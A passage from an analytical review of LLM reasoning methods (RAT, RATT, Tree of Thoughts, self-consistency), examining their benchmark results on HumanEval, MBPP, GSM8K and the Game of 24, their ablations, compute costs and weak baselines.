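The 19.2 percent improvement in writing has the same problem. The share of comparisons each method won is easier to interpret. With GPT-3.5, RAT won 81 percent, direct prompting 47, CoT 42, and the two versions of RAG 39 and 32. The writing test had only nine prompts, three each for survey articles, biographies and historical summaries. Good answers to all of them depend on correct facts, so the result may not carry over to fiction.

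### Programming problems

The code experiments used four sets of short Python problems. HumanEval has 164 problems, and HumanEval+ repeats them with about 80 times as many tests. MBPP contains problems for beginners, and MBPP+ adds tests to some of them. Wang and colleagues used only about 165 problems from each of the two MBPP sets, so in all four sets one problem changes a score by about 0.6 percentage points. The retrieval library held 452,000 pairs of text and code from notebooks on GitHub. The table shows pass@1 in percent. CodeLlama-7b is a small code model from Meta.

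| Model and benchmark | Direct | CoT | RAG, 1 doc | RAG, 5 docs | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 57.3 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.8 | **69.3** |
| GPT-4, HumanEval+ | 54.4 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 | **64.6** |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 60.0 | 61.2 | 58.5 | 60.1 | **68.9** |
| GPT-4, MBPP+ | 66.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.6 | **67.4** |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 50.5 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 45.5 | **59.3** |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval+ | 48.1 | 41.7 | 48.2 | 42.6 | **56.3** |
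| GPT-3.5, MBPP | **60.8** | 55.2 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP+ | 54.9 | 47.7 | 53.6 | 56.0 | **59.1** |
| CodeLlama-7b, HumanEval | 33.8 | 27.9 | 37.5 | 38.9 | **39.6** |
| CodeLlama-7b, HumanEval+ | 30.9 | 25.1 | 33.7 | 35.4 | **36.2** |
| CodeLlama-7b, MBPP | 39.3 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 34.1 | **40.9** |
| CodeLlama-7b, MBPP+ | 41.2 | 42.2 | **43.7** | 43.4 | 39.1 |

RAT came first in ten of the twelve rows, but some of its leads are tiny. With CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, it beat plain RAG by about one problem, and with GPT-4 on MBPP+ it beat direct prompting by two. The convincing leads are with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, where RAT beat the next-best method by 6.5 and 8.7 points.

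RAT scored lower than direct prompting twice, with GPT-3.5 on MBPP (59.3 percent against 60.8) and with CodeLlama-7b on MBPP+ (39.1 percent against 41.2). These gaps are only two to four problems, so they could be chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the CodeLlama result to small models' limited ability to learn from text in the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model got its best MBPP+ score from plain RAG, which also puts retrieved text in the prompt. They don't explain the GPT-3.5 result. Every method that added steps or documents did worse than direct prompting with GPT-3.5 on MBPP, so the simplest explanation is that the extra text interfered with solving easy problems.

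Chain-of-thought was a weak baseline here, scoring below direct prompting in ten of the twelve rows. Wang and colleagues told the model to think step by step but gave it no worked examples, and a program is already a sequence of steps. Comparing RAT with CoT alone therefore overstates RAT's benefit. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, RAT scores 12.0 points above CoT but 8.8 above direct prompting.

Even the direct baseline may be low. *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT solved 65.2 percent of HumanEval, more than GPT-3.5 solved with RAT in the RAT experiments, though the model versions and prompts may have differed. Wang and colleagues note that their direct scores differ slightly from a public leaderboard's because they averaged five runs. They used the same settings for every method, which makes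 the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much RAT would add to a better prompt.

The library might also contain solutions to the test problems, so Wang and colleagues removed snippets that closely resembled them. As a further check, they trained a version of CodeLlama-7b on the library. Its HumanEval score fell from 40.9 to 29.0 percent, while RAT with the original model reached 45.7 percent. This is evidence against widespread leaks, but weaker evidence against a few leaked solutions, because training on notebook code could harm the model's general performance enough to hide their benefit.

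Plain RAG's uneven results are typical of code generation. *CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested ten search systems and ten language models on programming tasks. Good documents helped, but the search systems often failed to find them, and the models made limited use of the documents they received. RAT's drafted queries address the first problem, and its step-by-step revision is meant to address the second.

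### Which part of the method does the work

Wang and colleagues ran two ablations on HumanEval with GPT-3.5, one of which varied the search query. Searching with the question alone gave 50.6 percent, searching once with the entire drafted chain gave 53.9, and RAT, which searches again as the draft changes, gave 59.2. Using the drafted chain as the query therefore added 3.3 points, or about five problems. The other 5.3 points came from the rest of the procedure, which includes several rounds of revision as well as better queries.

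The other ablation compared two ways of revising the draft. In the causal version, each step's revision builds on the corrected steps before it. In the non-causal version, the program uses the initial draft to retrieve everything at once, and the model then writes the final answer.

| GPT-3.5, pass@1 | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no retrieval | 47.3% | 41.7% |
| All at once (non-causal) | 57.3% | 54.9% |
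| Step by step (causal) | 59.2% | 56.3% |

Step-by-step revision, RAT's most distinctive feature, added 1.9 points on HumanEval and 1.4 on HumanEval+, which is two or three problems out of 164. The model got nearly all of its improvement over CoT by using its whole draft to retrieve and then answering once. These programs are short, though, and an early mistake does less harm in a ten-line function than in a 13-step plan. Wang and colleagues did not run the ablation on Minecraft, where step-by-step revision should matter most.

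*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gain from including a draft answer in the query, but a smaller one. A small reasoning model retrieved solved examples as it worked on 500 competition problems. It scored 91.0 percent when the query included its provisional answer and 90.2 percent when the query was the question alone.

### Mathematics with a library of code

For the mathematics test, GPT-3.5 answered each word problem by writing a Python program, which the computer ran, so even direct prompting produced written-out calculations. Wang and colleagues used the first 200 questions of GSM8K and of GSM-Hard, which has the same kind of problem with larger numbers, and averaged three attempts per question.

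| Method (GPT-3.5) | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 65.9% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 63.8% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| RAG, 1 document | 61.8% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| RAG, 5 documents | 61.8% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| RAT | 71.4% | 67.3% | 69.4% |

The paper gives two figures for RAT's average gain, 16.96 percent in the abstract and 18.44 percent in the discussion of results. Both are relative improvements, and they use different baselines:

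over direct prompting: 69.35 / 58.56 = 1.184

over RAG with five documents: 69.35 / 59.30 = 1.169

The abstract's figure thus seems to be RAT's gain over five-document RAG, although the results table presents it as a gain over direct prompting. The other gains in that column, except CoT's, also compare each method with the row above it instead of with direct prompting. The mistake slightly understates RAT's improvement. RAT gained 10.8 percentage points over direct prompting and 10.1 over five-document RAG.

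It is less clear why RAT helped with mathematics at all. Its library was the same collection of notebook code used for the programming problems, which can show how to write a calculation in Python but not whether a word problem calls for adding or subtracting. Plain RAG with this library lowered the GSM8K score by four points. Wang and colleagues credit RAT's success in mathematics to its ability to verify each step against external sources. A simpler explanation is that the model reread and corrected its work several times, which may help whatever the documents contain, and their experiment can't separate the two causes. In the ToT writing experiment, GPT-4 improved its own passages this way without any documents.

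A control that revised the draft the same number of times with no documents, or with random ones, would have shown how much of the gain came from relevant documents. Singh and colleagues ran a control with random examples. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, their smallest Qwen3 model scored 22.2 percent when it thought for longer, 27.8 percent with randomly chosen solved examples, and 35.6 percent with relevant ones. Random examples therefore produced over a third of that model's gain. They also helped two of the other four models and hurt the remaining two.

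Retrieval from general libraries helps stronger models inconsistently. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, gave three models passages from GitHub before they answered. On 60 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 rose from 86.7 to 91.7 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 53.3 to 60.0, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 78.3 to 76.7. On programming problems, all three scored lower than without retrieval. This was plain RAG with a single search, so it doesn't test RAT's revisions, but it suggests that a collection of code is an unreliable source for either subject.

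### What the rounds cost

Since each round rewrites all the steps so far, the amount of generated text grows faster than the number of steps. If all steps are equally long, a draft of n steps followed by n rounds of revision produces

n + (1 + 2 + … + n) = n + n(n + 1)/2

steps' worth of text. For five steps that is 20, four times as much as CoT. For a plan of 13 steps it is 104, eight times as much. The estimate leaves out the search queries and the reading of documents.

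Wang and colleagues' timings for writing fit this estimate. Generation took 3.6 seconds with CoT and 12.8 seconds with RAT. Including searching and downloading, RAT took 18.5 seconds per answer and RAG with five documents took 17.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues limited RAT to five retrievals here so that it read no more documents than RAG. The golden-apple plan, with a page for each of its 13 steps, evidently did not have that limit.

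RAT therefore cost about as much as the competing retrieval method and took five times as long as CoT. None of the baselines spent a similar amount on extra attempts without retrieval. On HumanEval, five direct attempts by GPT-3.5 included a correct program for 72.6 percent of problems, while a single RAT answer was correct for 59.3 percent. A programmer who has tests can pick out the correct program, so several cheap attempts may be the better choice for them.

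### One draft, one plan

RAT generates a single draft and never compares it with another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *RATT* that it can therefore settle on a poor solution, and they propose a tree-shaped alternative. Retrieved documents can correct the facts in a plan without showing that the plan itself is bad.

In ChatGPT's CoT plan for the golden apple, the player smelts iron, makes a bucket, fills it with water, and combines the water with an apple. The real recipe takes eight gold ingots and an apple. If RAT started from this draft, it would search for bucket recipes when revising the bucket step, find that a bucket does take three iron ingots, and leave the step unchanged. It would probably not retrieve the golden apple recipe until the last round, when no earlier step had collected any gold. The model could then rewrite the whole plan. But the revision prompt that Wang and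 colleagues published for writing tasks includes an instruction to keep the structure of the answer, and a model that follows such an instruction is more likely to patch the last step than to replace the plan.

A method that drafted several plans could abandon the bucket early if its evaluator identified the mistake. In the Game of 24, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct but leaves no way to reach 24, and retrieved documents would not reveal the problem.

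RAT also has trouble with steps that are missing from the draft, because its queries come from the draft. Its published plan for the golden apple has the correct recipe, with gold, and is much better than the CoT plan. But Wang and colleagues point out that the player smelts iron in a furnace they never build. The player also uses a crafting table without making one, and has four sticks for three pickaxes that need two each. Every step agrees with its own web page, but the player still could not carry out the plan. None of the 13 pages RAT fetched is specifically about furnaces or crafting tables, since no step of the plan was about making them.

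Wang and colleagues name three limitations of RAT. First, it depends on the underlying model's ability to reason in steps and use text in its prompt, so they doubt that it would help models that are much weaker. Second, it depends on its library. A library without relevant material is useless, and a very large one is expensive to maintain and harder to search precisely. Third, its fixed sequence of steps is wasteful for simple questions and too rigid for some hard ones, for which they suggest structures such as ToT.

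## Retrieval Augmented Thought Tree: a test of both methods' weaknesses

Retrieval Augmented Thought Tree (RATT), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025, is an attempt to combine ToT's ability to abandon a bad plan with RAT's ability to look things up. They argue that complex tasks need both correct facts and a choice of plans, so ToT should fail because it can't look anything up, and RAT because it has only one plan.

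### The case against each method

The first argument against ToT is that a false claim near the root of the tree carries over into every branch below it. ToT relies on its evaluator to catch such errors, but the evaluator is usually the same model that wrote the thought, so it may make the same mistake. The rejected crossword word "agend" and ToT's tiny gain on StrategyQA both fit this account. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues add that ToT's weak selection can produce so many branches and so much text that the model loses focus.

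Zhang and colleagues argue that RAT can produce a poor plan even when each step is accurate. They also object to checking only after the chain is complete, because by then later steps depend on early mistakes, and a late correction can introduce new ones. They want the model to check facts at every step, while it can still choose among alternatives.

The RATT paper illustrates both methods' weaknesses with the question "How does a cat catch and eat fish?" In its sketch of ToT, two of three first thoughts describe the cat as a land animal, and the third calls it aquatic, like a fish. The third branch then has the cat swim after its prey. In the sketch of RAT, a document corrects "aquatic animal" to "land animal", but the chain goes on to reason that land animals can't swim and therefore can't catch fish, so the cat can't eat fish. RATT corrects the aquatic thought, adds the fact that cats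 have special skills for catching fish, and ends by explaining how they do it.

The example doesn't cleanly separate the two weaknesses. RAT would also search for the false statement "Land animals can't swim," so the chain fails because of a second missed fact, not its plan. The bucket plan for the golden apple is a better example. The ToT sketch also assumes the evaluator would keep the aquatic cat even though two of the three branches contradict it.

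### One round of RATT

RATT runs for T rounds and writes m thoughts in each. A round works as follows.

1. The model receives the task and the merged text from the previous round, and writes a thought. In the first round there is no earlier text.
2. The program computes embeddings of the task and the thought, joins them into one query, and retrieves the documents with the highest cosine similarity.
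3. The model rewrites the thought with the help of those documents.
4. The program repeats steps 1 to 3 until it has m corrected thoughts.
5. The model merges the corrected thoughts into a single text, which starts the next round.

After the last round, one more call turns the merged text into the answer. With x for the task, R for the retrieved documents and a star for corrected or merged text, the model calls in round t are:

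nₜ⁽ˡ⁾ ~ p( · | x, n*ₜ₋₁), for l = 1, …, m

n*ₜ⁽ˡ⁾ ~ p( · | nₜ⁽ˡ⁾, R⁽ˡ⁾)

n*ₜ ~ p( · | x, n*ₜ⁽¹⁾, …, n*ₜ⁽ᵐ⁾)

This is the simplest reading of the paper, which describes the loop in more than one way. In the pseudocode, the program appends each corrected thought to the working text before the model writes the next, so the model can respond to earlier thoughts from the same round. In the prompts for the writing task, several "agents" answer separately.

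Despite its name, RATT doesn't search a tree as ToT does. It merges its m thoughts into one text each round, so no alternative branch survives. In Besta and colleagues' terms, it is a graph, because the merged thought has several parents. ToT with b = 5 carries five candidates forward and can still use the fourth if the first three fail, whereas RATT can't recover the best idea if the merge drops it.

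Merging answers also differs from choosing between them. In writing tasks, the model gets a merge prompt to produce a fuller answer by "integrating all relevant details from these answers", and three biographies of the same novelist can each contribute details to a fourth. Two openings in the Game of 24 can't be combined this way. Starting with 13 − 9 uses the 9 and rules out 4 + 9, so the model has to pick one opening without any instruction to compare them.

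Zhang and colleagues write that the model also looks ahead from each thought, judging the next steps and simulating where they lead. Neither their pseudocode nor their published prompts include this step, so any comparison of plans must happen during the merge or while the model writes the thoughts.

### Counting the calls

Each round needs m calls to write thoughts, m calls to correct them and one to merge them. With the final call, the total is

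calls = T(2m + 1) + 1

With three thoughts per round, as in the cat example, and five rounds, as in the Game of 24 experiment, Retrieval Augmented Thought Tree makes 5 × 7 + 1 = 36 calls and 15 searches, while CoT needs one call.

This is a minimum. In the writing prompts, the program cuts each draft into chunks and makes three calls per chunk, one to write a search query, one to extract the relevant parts of a document, and one to revise the chunk. With m drafts of c chunks each and one document per search, a round takes m(1 + 3c) + 1 calls. Three drafts of four chunks take 40 calls per round, or 200 over five rounds. Zhang and colleagues list high computational demands among RATT's limitations, along with its dependence on good prompts and a good library.

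### Results with GPT-3.5 Turbo

The main experiments all used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model when the first version of the paper appeared in 2024. The HumanEval test used the same kind of GitHub notebook library as the RAT experiments. The Game of 24 test used 100 puzzles drawn at random from 4nums.com, and each method could make as many calls as its design required.

| Method (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@5 | Game of 24 |
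|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 50.49% | 72.56% | 7.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 47.31% | 75.88% | 5.1% |
| Self-consistency | – | – | 11.2% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 49.36% | 77.73% | 14.0% |
| RAG, 1 document | 50.61% | 76.22% | – |
| RAG, 5 documents | 45.49% | 74.39% | – |
| RAT | 59.27% | 80.49% | 9.0% |
| RATT, 3 rounds | – | – | 25.9% |
| RATT | **69.70%** | **83.53%** | **31.8%** |

RATT scored highest on every test. On HumanEval, it solved about 17 more of the 164 problems than RAT on the first attempt, but only about five more when each method had five attempts. In the Game of 24, it solved more than twice as many puzzles as ToT, and the 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

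For the writing test, RATT and RAT could search English Wikipedia. GPT-4 and human experts each did half of the reviews, scoring the writing out of 10 for soundness, relevance, coherence and clarity. RATT scored highest on all four criteria in each of three tasks. The example prompt asks for an account of Jin Yong's life, so, as in the RAT experiments, much of this "creative" writing depends on facts. Zhang and colleagues don't report the human and GPT-4 scores separately, so we can't tell whether the human experts shared GPT-4's preference.

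Their most direct test of factual accuracy used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They measured how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer, and had a separately trained model judge whether the answer was true. They report that RATT improved factual correctness over direct prompting, CoT, ToT and RAT. The comparison did not include plain RAG, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have come from giving the model a relevant Wikipedia page.

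### Do the gains come from combining facts and plans?

The best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim is that RATT improves on CoT by more than the other two methods combined. If considering several plans and retrieving facts helped independently, we would expect a method that does both to gain roughly the sum. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Gain over CoT | HumanEval, pass@1 | Game of 24 |
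|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| RAT | 12.0 | 3.9 |
| The two gains added | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| RATT | 22.4 | 26.7 |

On HumanEval, RATT gains 8 points beyond the sum, as expected if facts and plans reinforce each other. But it gains 14 points beyond the sum in the Game of 24, where Zhang and colleagues gave it no document library because they wanted to test the structure alone. Retrieved facts can't explain that larger surplus, so something else in the procedure must have produced it, and that could have contributed on HumanEval too.

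The most likely explanation for RATT's gain is the number of attempts. A single direct answer solved 7.6 percent of the puzzles. Five independent answers per puzzle would solve at most 1 − 0.924⁵ = 33 percent, and fifteen, the number of thoughts in five rounds of three, at most 69 percent. Real figures would be lower, because a model that fails a puzzle once is likely to fail it again. But repeated guessing could still reach RATT's 31.8 percent if the model recognises a correct expression when it produces one. The rise from 25.9 percent after three rounds to 31.8 after five also fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave no baseline the same number of calls, so we can't tell from their results whether RATT did better because of its structure or because it made more calls.

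The ToT baseline may also have been weak. Zhang and colleagues cite an independent developer's version of ToT. The original ToT package, Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, carries a warning that this version "CANNOT replicate paper results" and that users have reported trouble running it. The scores also give some reason for concern. On the harder puzzles of the original experiment, Yao and colleagues found that ToT roughly tripled GPT-3.5's score, from 6 percent with direct prompting to 19 percent. On Zhang and colleagues' random puzzles, direct prompting scored slightly higher, at 7.6 percent, but ToT reached only 14.0 percent. If ToT had tripled the direct score there too, it would have reached about 23 percent, and RATT's lead would have been 9 points instead of 18.

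Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a low score. When Princeton NLP repeated the original GPT-4 experiment, random sampling lowered ToT's score by five points, from 74 percent of puzzles solved to 69 percent.

Zhang and colleagues very probably copied their HumanEval baselines from Wang and colleagues' published results for RAT, and ran only ToT and RATT themselves. All ten scores for direct prompting, CoT, RAT and the two versions of RAG match the published ones to the second decimal, which would almost never happen in fresh runs of a model that samples at random. Reusing the scores is fair only if the model version, prompts and test procedure were the same. In the earlier evaluation, ChatGPT solved 65.2 percent of HumanEval directly, about 15 points more than the 50.49 percent reported here. That gap is larger than RATT's 10-point lead over RAT, so an unnoticed difference in set-up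 could account for all of that lead.

Even if we take its results at face value, RATT is inefficient on these problems. It makes dozens of calls per answer, yet it solved slightly fewer problems than five direct attempts checked by tests.

### A rerun with a newer model

Tang and Wu (2025), in *Chain or tree?*, compared RATT with their own method, Matrix of Thought, using GPT-4o-mini and 100 random puzzles from the same website. In Matrix of Thought, the model sees part of the previous thought as it writes each new one, so that it tries a different strategy, and the program retrieves documents twice per round instead of once per thought.

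| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | Game of 24 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17% |
| Chain-of-thought | 28% |
| RAT | 34% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 36% |
| RATT without documents | 42% |
| RATT | 45% |
| Matrix of Thought without documents | 52% |
| Matrix of Thought | 66% |

RATT still beat ToT, but by 9 points instead of 18, and a gap of that size on 100 puzzles could easily be chance. Without documents, RATT solved only three fewer puzzles, while Tang and Wu's own method solved 14 fewer, a drop that is hard to explain in an arithmetic game. They conclude that reasoning ability matters more here than the documents.

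Their ToT baseline also looks weak. *MDToC* measured ToT at 56 percent with the same model, which would put ToT ahead of RATT. Tang and Wu had as much reason as Zhang and colleagues to focus on their own method, and neither study includes ToT with well-tuned prompts.

Tang and Wu also ran all the methods on factual questions, which test the claim about missing facts more directly than a number game. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions need facts from several sources. The table shows the share of answers that matched the reference answer exactly.

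| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 29.8% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
| Plain RAG | 25.8% | 25.4% | 24.4% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 30.5% | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| RAT | **33.8%** | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| RATT | 32.3% | **27.9%** | **28.4%** |

ToT did barely better than direct prompting, as expected if its branches all lack the same facts. RATT beat ToT on all three sets, by 1.8, 1.2 and 4.7 points. It lost to RAT on the single-fact questions, beat it by about two questions on HotpotQA, and had a clear lead only on 2WikiMultihopQA (4.5 points, or about 22 questions). These gains are small for a method that makes dozens of calls.

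Tang and Wu compared each older method only with their own, on long answers about biology, law, computer science and physics, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against their method, RATT won 17 percent of comparisons on average and RAT won 15 percent. Using several drafts seems to have improved little on RAT here, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that RATT had a clear lead in their writing test.

RATT was also slow, taking about 22 minutes per HotpotQA question compared with about three for Matrix of Thought. For four rounds of three thoughts, the pseudocode implies 29 calls for RATT, and Tang and Wu's description of Matrix of Thought implies 16, which is too small a difference to explain a sevenfold gap. If RATT's calls also took about 12 seconds each, it could make some 110 of them in 22 minutes. The real program probably revises drafts chunk by chunk, as the writing prompts do, which would take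 more calls.

### Successors and missing controls

Later researchers have adopted the general idea of combining trees with retrieval more than RATT's particular loop. The survey *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (2025) lists RATT next to methods such as AirRAG and MCTS-RAG, which use Monte Carlo tree search. This search tries many branches, keeps a running estimate of how well each has done, and returns more often to the better ones. Rival branches therefore stay available, whereas RATT merges them. Tree-based retrieval can still be inefficient, however. According to *PruneRAG* (2026), existing methods tend to generate many redundant nodes and documents on complex questions, which is similar to Zhang and colleagues' complaint about ToT.

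Other work develops the fact-checking without the tree. *CheckRLM* (2026) describes a method for checking reasoning models' thoughts against retrieved knowledge, with RAT as one of its baselines.

*TreeRare* (2025), a study of questions that need several documents, gives ToT, CoT and self-consistency access to the same Wikipedia collection. Zhang and colleagues needed this control for their claim about ToT. ToT lacks facts because it isn't connected to a source of them, and a version with a search tool might do as well as RATT without any merging.

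They also needed a fixed budget. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Thinking Costs Tokens* with a recent model, GPT-5.4 mini. They gave two systems 1,000 questions about financial reports and the same token limits, with cheaper input tokens counting for less. One system retrieved documents and answered in a single call. The other made a plan, retrieved documents, wrote one or more candidate answers, and used a program to check their arithmetic and citations.

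At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single-call system answered 18 percent of the questions correctly and the planning system almost none, because planning used up the budget. The planning system led by 24 percent to 20.6 at 1,500 tokens and by about 44 to 40 at 42,000. This lead of a few points is much smaller than RATT's lead over its baselines. Even this test may favour the planning system, since the single-call system could use a larger budget only to read more documents, not to make more attempts.

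### What the evidence supports

Both diagnoses describe the algorithms correctly. ToT has no step that consults a document, and RAT has no step that compares two drafts. But Zhang and colleagues' experiments largely leave open whether these gaps cause the failures on complex tasks. RATT changes several things at once: it adds documents, writes more drafts, merges them, and makes many more calls. They ran no ablation that removes one of these changes while keeping the others. The evidence that missing facts cause failures is somewhat stronger, because ToT gains so little on factual questions in two independent studies. The evidence for missing plans is weaker, because RATT has no explicit step that ranks plans and its lead over RAT might come from extra attempts.

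Tang and Wu's ablations of Matrix of Thought come closest to testing the two parts separately. On HotpotQA, the full method answered 31.8 percent of the questions exactly, compared with 27.8 percent without documents and 27.5 percent without the step that shows each draft part of the one before. On Natural Questions, the score fell from 36.8 percent to 31.8 and 32.7 percent, respectively. Removing either part lowered the score by four or five points, which suggests that facts and varied drafts both matter on such questions. But the version without that step still writes and merges several drafts, so the ablation measures the effect of making drafts differ, not the effect of comparing rival plans.

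## Tree of Thoughts and chain-of-thought at equal cost

The RATT experiments did not show whether RATT did better because of its method or because it used more compute. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024; a different team from RAT's) reran seven strategies and tracked how much compute each one used. Most of the elaborate strategies lost their lead once plain self-consistency was given as much compute. ToT with GPT-4 was the main exception.

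### Three ways to count cost

They measured cost in calls, tokens and dollars. With n_in for the tokens a model reads and n_out for those it writes,

tokens = n_in + n_out

dollars = a × n_in + b × n_out

where a and b are the provider's prices. A program that samples 20 answers from one prompt pays for the prompt once, but this still counts as 20 calls.

The number of calls is easy to work out in advance, but comparing strategies by calls can be misleading. To show this, they designed a strategy that writes about four responses in each of its 15 calls. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it appeared to beat self-consistency when cost was measured in calls, but never did when cost was measured in tokens. They recommend tokens as the fairest general measure.

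### The elaborate strategies with a matched baseline

The comparison covered seven strategies, including ToT. The baseline was self-consistency over CoT samples. In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model answer, read each other's answers, and answer again. In Reflexion, the model criticises its own answer and retries. Plan and Solve has the model write a plan first, Least to Most splits the question into smaller ones, and Progressive Hints gives the model its earlier answers as hints.

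The five datasets were GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (university-level questions that require theorems), CSQA (common-sense questions) and HotpotQA, with 100 random questions from each. Wang, Jain and colleagues tested ToT on the Game of 24 instead, using the same 100 puzzles as Yao and colleagues, so their conclusion about ToT is based on one game.

Each question had a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens. This allowed 20 independent chains for self-consistency, three rounds of debate among six copies of the model (18 calls), or ten Reflexion attempts with nine critiques between them (19 calls). Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. Plan and Solve beat it on HotpotQA, but only when combined with self-consistency's voting.

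Debate can use a larger token budget without scoring much higher. Its first round is identical to six independent chains, and up to that point it scores the same as self-consistency. In later rounds, each copy of the model reads all the previous answers, which uses many more tokens and makes the answers more alike. Voting helps most when samples make different mistakes, so debate's score flattened while self-consistency's kept rising.

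Reflexion's weakness was its judge. It beat self-consistency by a wide margin when an oracle revealed whether each answer was right, but fell behind when GPT-4 was the judge. In a separate test, GPT-4 approved 99.2 percent of correct answers on GSM8K but caught only 15.6 percent of wrong ones. It caught only 2.9 percent of wrong answers on HotpotQA, so a retry loop with GPT-4 as the judge would rarely retry a wrong answer.

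### Tree of Thoughts against 100 chains

Wang, Jain and colleagues report that ToT trailed self-consistency "by a considerable margin" with GPT-3.5 and beat every other strategy by a big margin with GPT-4. They attribute the GPT-4 result to the other methods levelling off early. The detailed scores complicate the GPT-3.5 finding:

| Game of 24 | Returned answer correct | At least one candidate correct |
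|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts | 25% | 35% |

With GPT-3.5, ToT trails only in the best-of-k column on the right. When each method must return one answer, ToT leads by 25 percent to 4 percent. Best of k is realistic in this game, but the 11-point gap could be due to chance. The result is also no reason to prefer voting with a weak model on tasks without a checker.

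With GPT-4, ToT leads in both columns, but the budgets weren't equal. ToT cost about $1.60 per puzzle, which would have bought about 340 chains at Yao and colleagues' price of $0.47 per 100. The case for ToT therefore depends on the levelling off in chain-of-thought's results, which means another 240 chains would have helped little.

### Splitting the budget between generator and evaluator

They also varied the two roles separately, with five states kept at each step:

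| Generator | Evaluator | Returned answer correct | At least one candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, 3 ratings per state | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, 1 rating per state | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | random choice | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |

Yao and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed the two models. A weaker generator hurt results far more than a weaker evaluator did. But the search still needs some evaluator, because when random choices replaced it, ToT did worse than a single GPT-4 chain, which was right 7.6 percent of the time.

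Running ToT on all 100 puzzles cost $159.87 with GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, and $33.53 with GPT-3.5 as evaluator. The paper pairs these costs with accuracies of 76 and 72 percent, which count a puzzle as solved if any final candidate is right. Counting only the answer ToT returned, accuracy was 74 and 68 percent, so the GPT-4 evaluator solved six more puzzles at an extra cost of $126, or about $21 each. If the generator cost roughly the same in both runs, GPT-4's ratings made up at least 79 percent of the $159.87.

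The cheaper version comes closest to an equal-cost comparison. It cost $0.34 per puzzle, less than sampling 100 chains, and solved 68 percent of the puzzles, compared with 17 percent for voting and 56 percent for chains with a perfect checker.

ToT's standard settings also seem wasteful. Wang, Jain and colleagues describe the drop in performance from using one rating instead of three as significant, but the returned answer was right only one percentage point less often. Keeping three states instead of five gave 77 percent, slightly more than the standard setting.

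### Why voting helps on some problems only

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are:

P(vote right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With five votes, the chance of a correct majority is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68 if p = 0.6, and 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.32 if p = 0.4. With 101 votes, the chances are about 0.98 and 0.02. Voting increases the chance of choosing the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

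Average accuracy over a dataset depends on the mix of questions. If 70 questions in 100 have p = 0.6 and the other 30 have p = 0.4, accuracy is 54 percent with one sample and 57 percent with five, and it approaches 70 percent as the number of votes grows. With the proportions reversed, it falls from 46 percent towards 30. Wang, Jain and colleagues confirmed that more samples lower the score on questions selected because the majority answer was wrong.

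With more than two possible answers, the threshold can lie well below one half, because the right answer can win the vote without a majority. Self-consistency improves steadily with more samples only on questions above the threshold, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steady improvement as a property of the method.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a right answer less likely. Two small models answered 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting over all 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 and 65.7 percent of the questions, respectively. The averages still rose because the gains on a minority of questions were larger than the losses on the others.

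Agreement among a model's samples is a poor guide for deciding when to vote. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the vote was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama. Using early agreement to decide when to stop sampling saved some samples but didn't improve accuracy.

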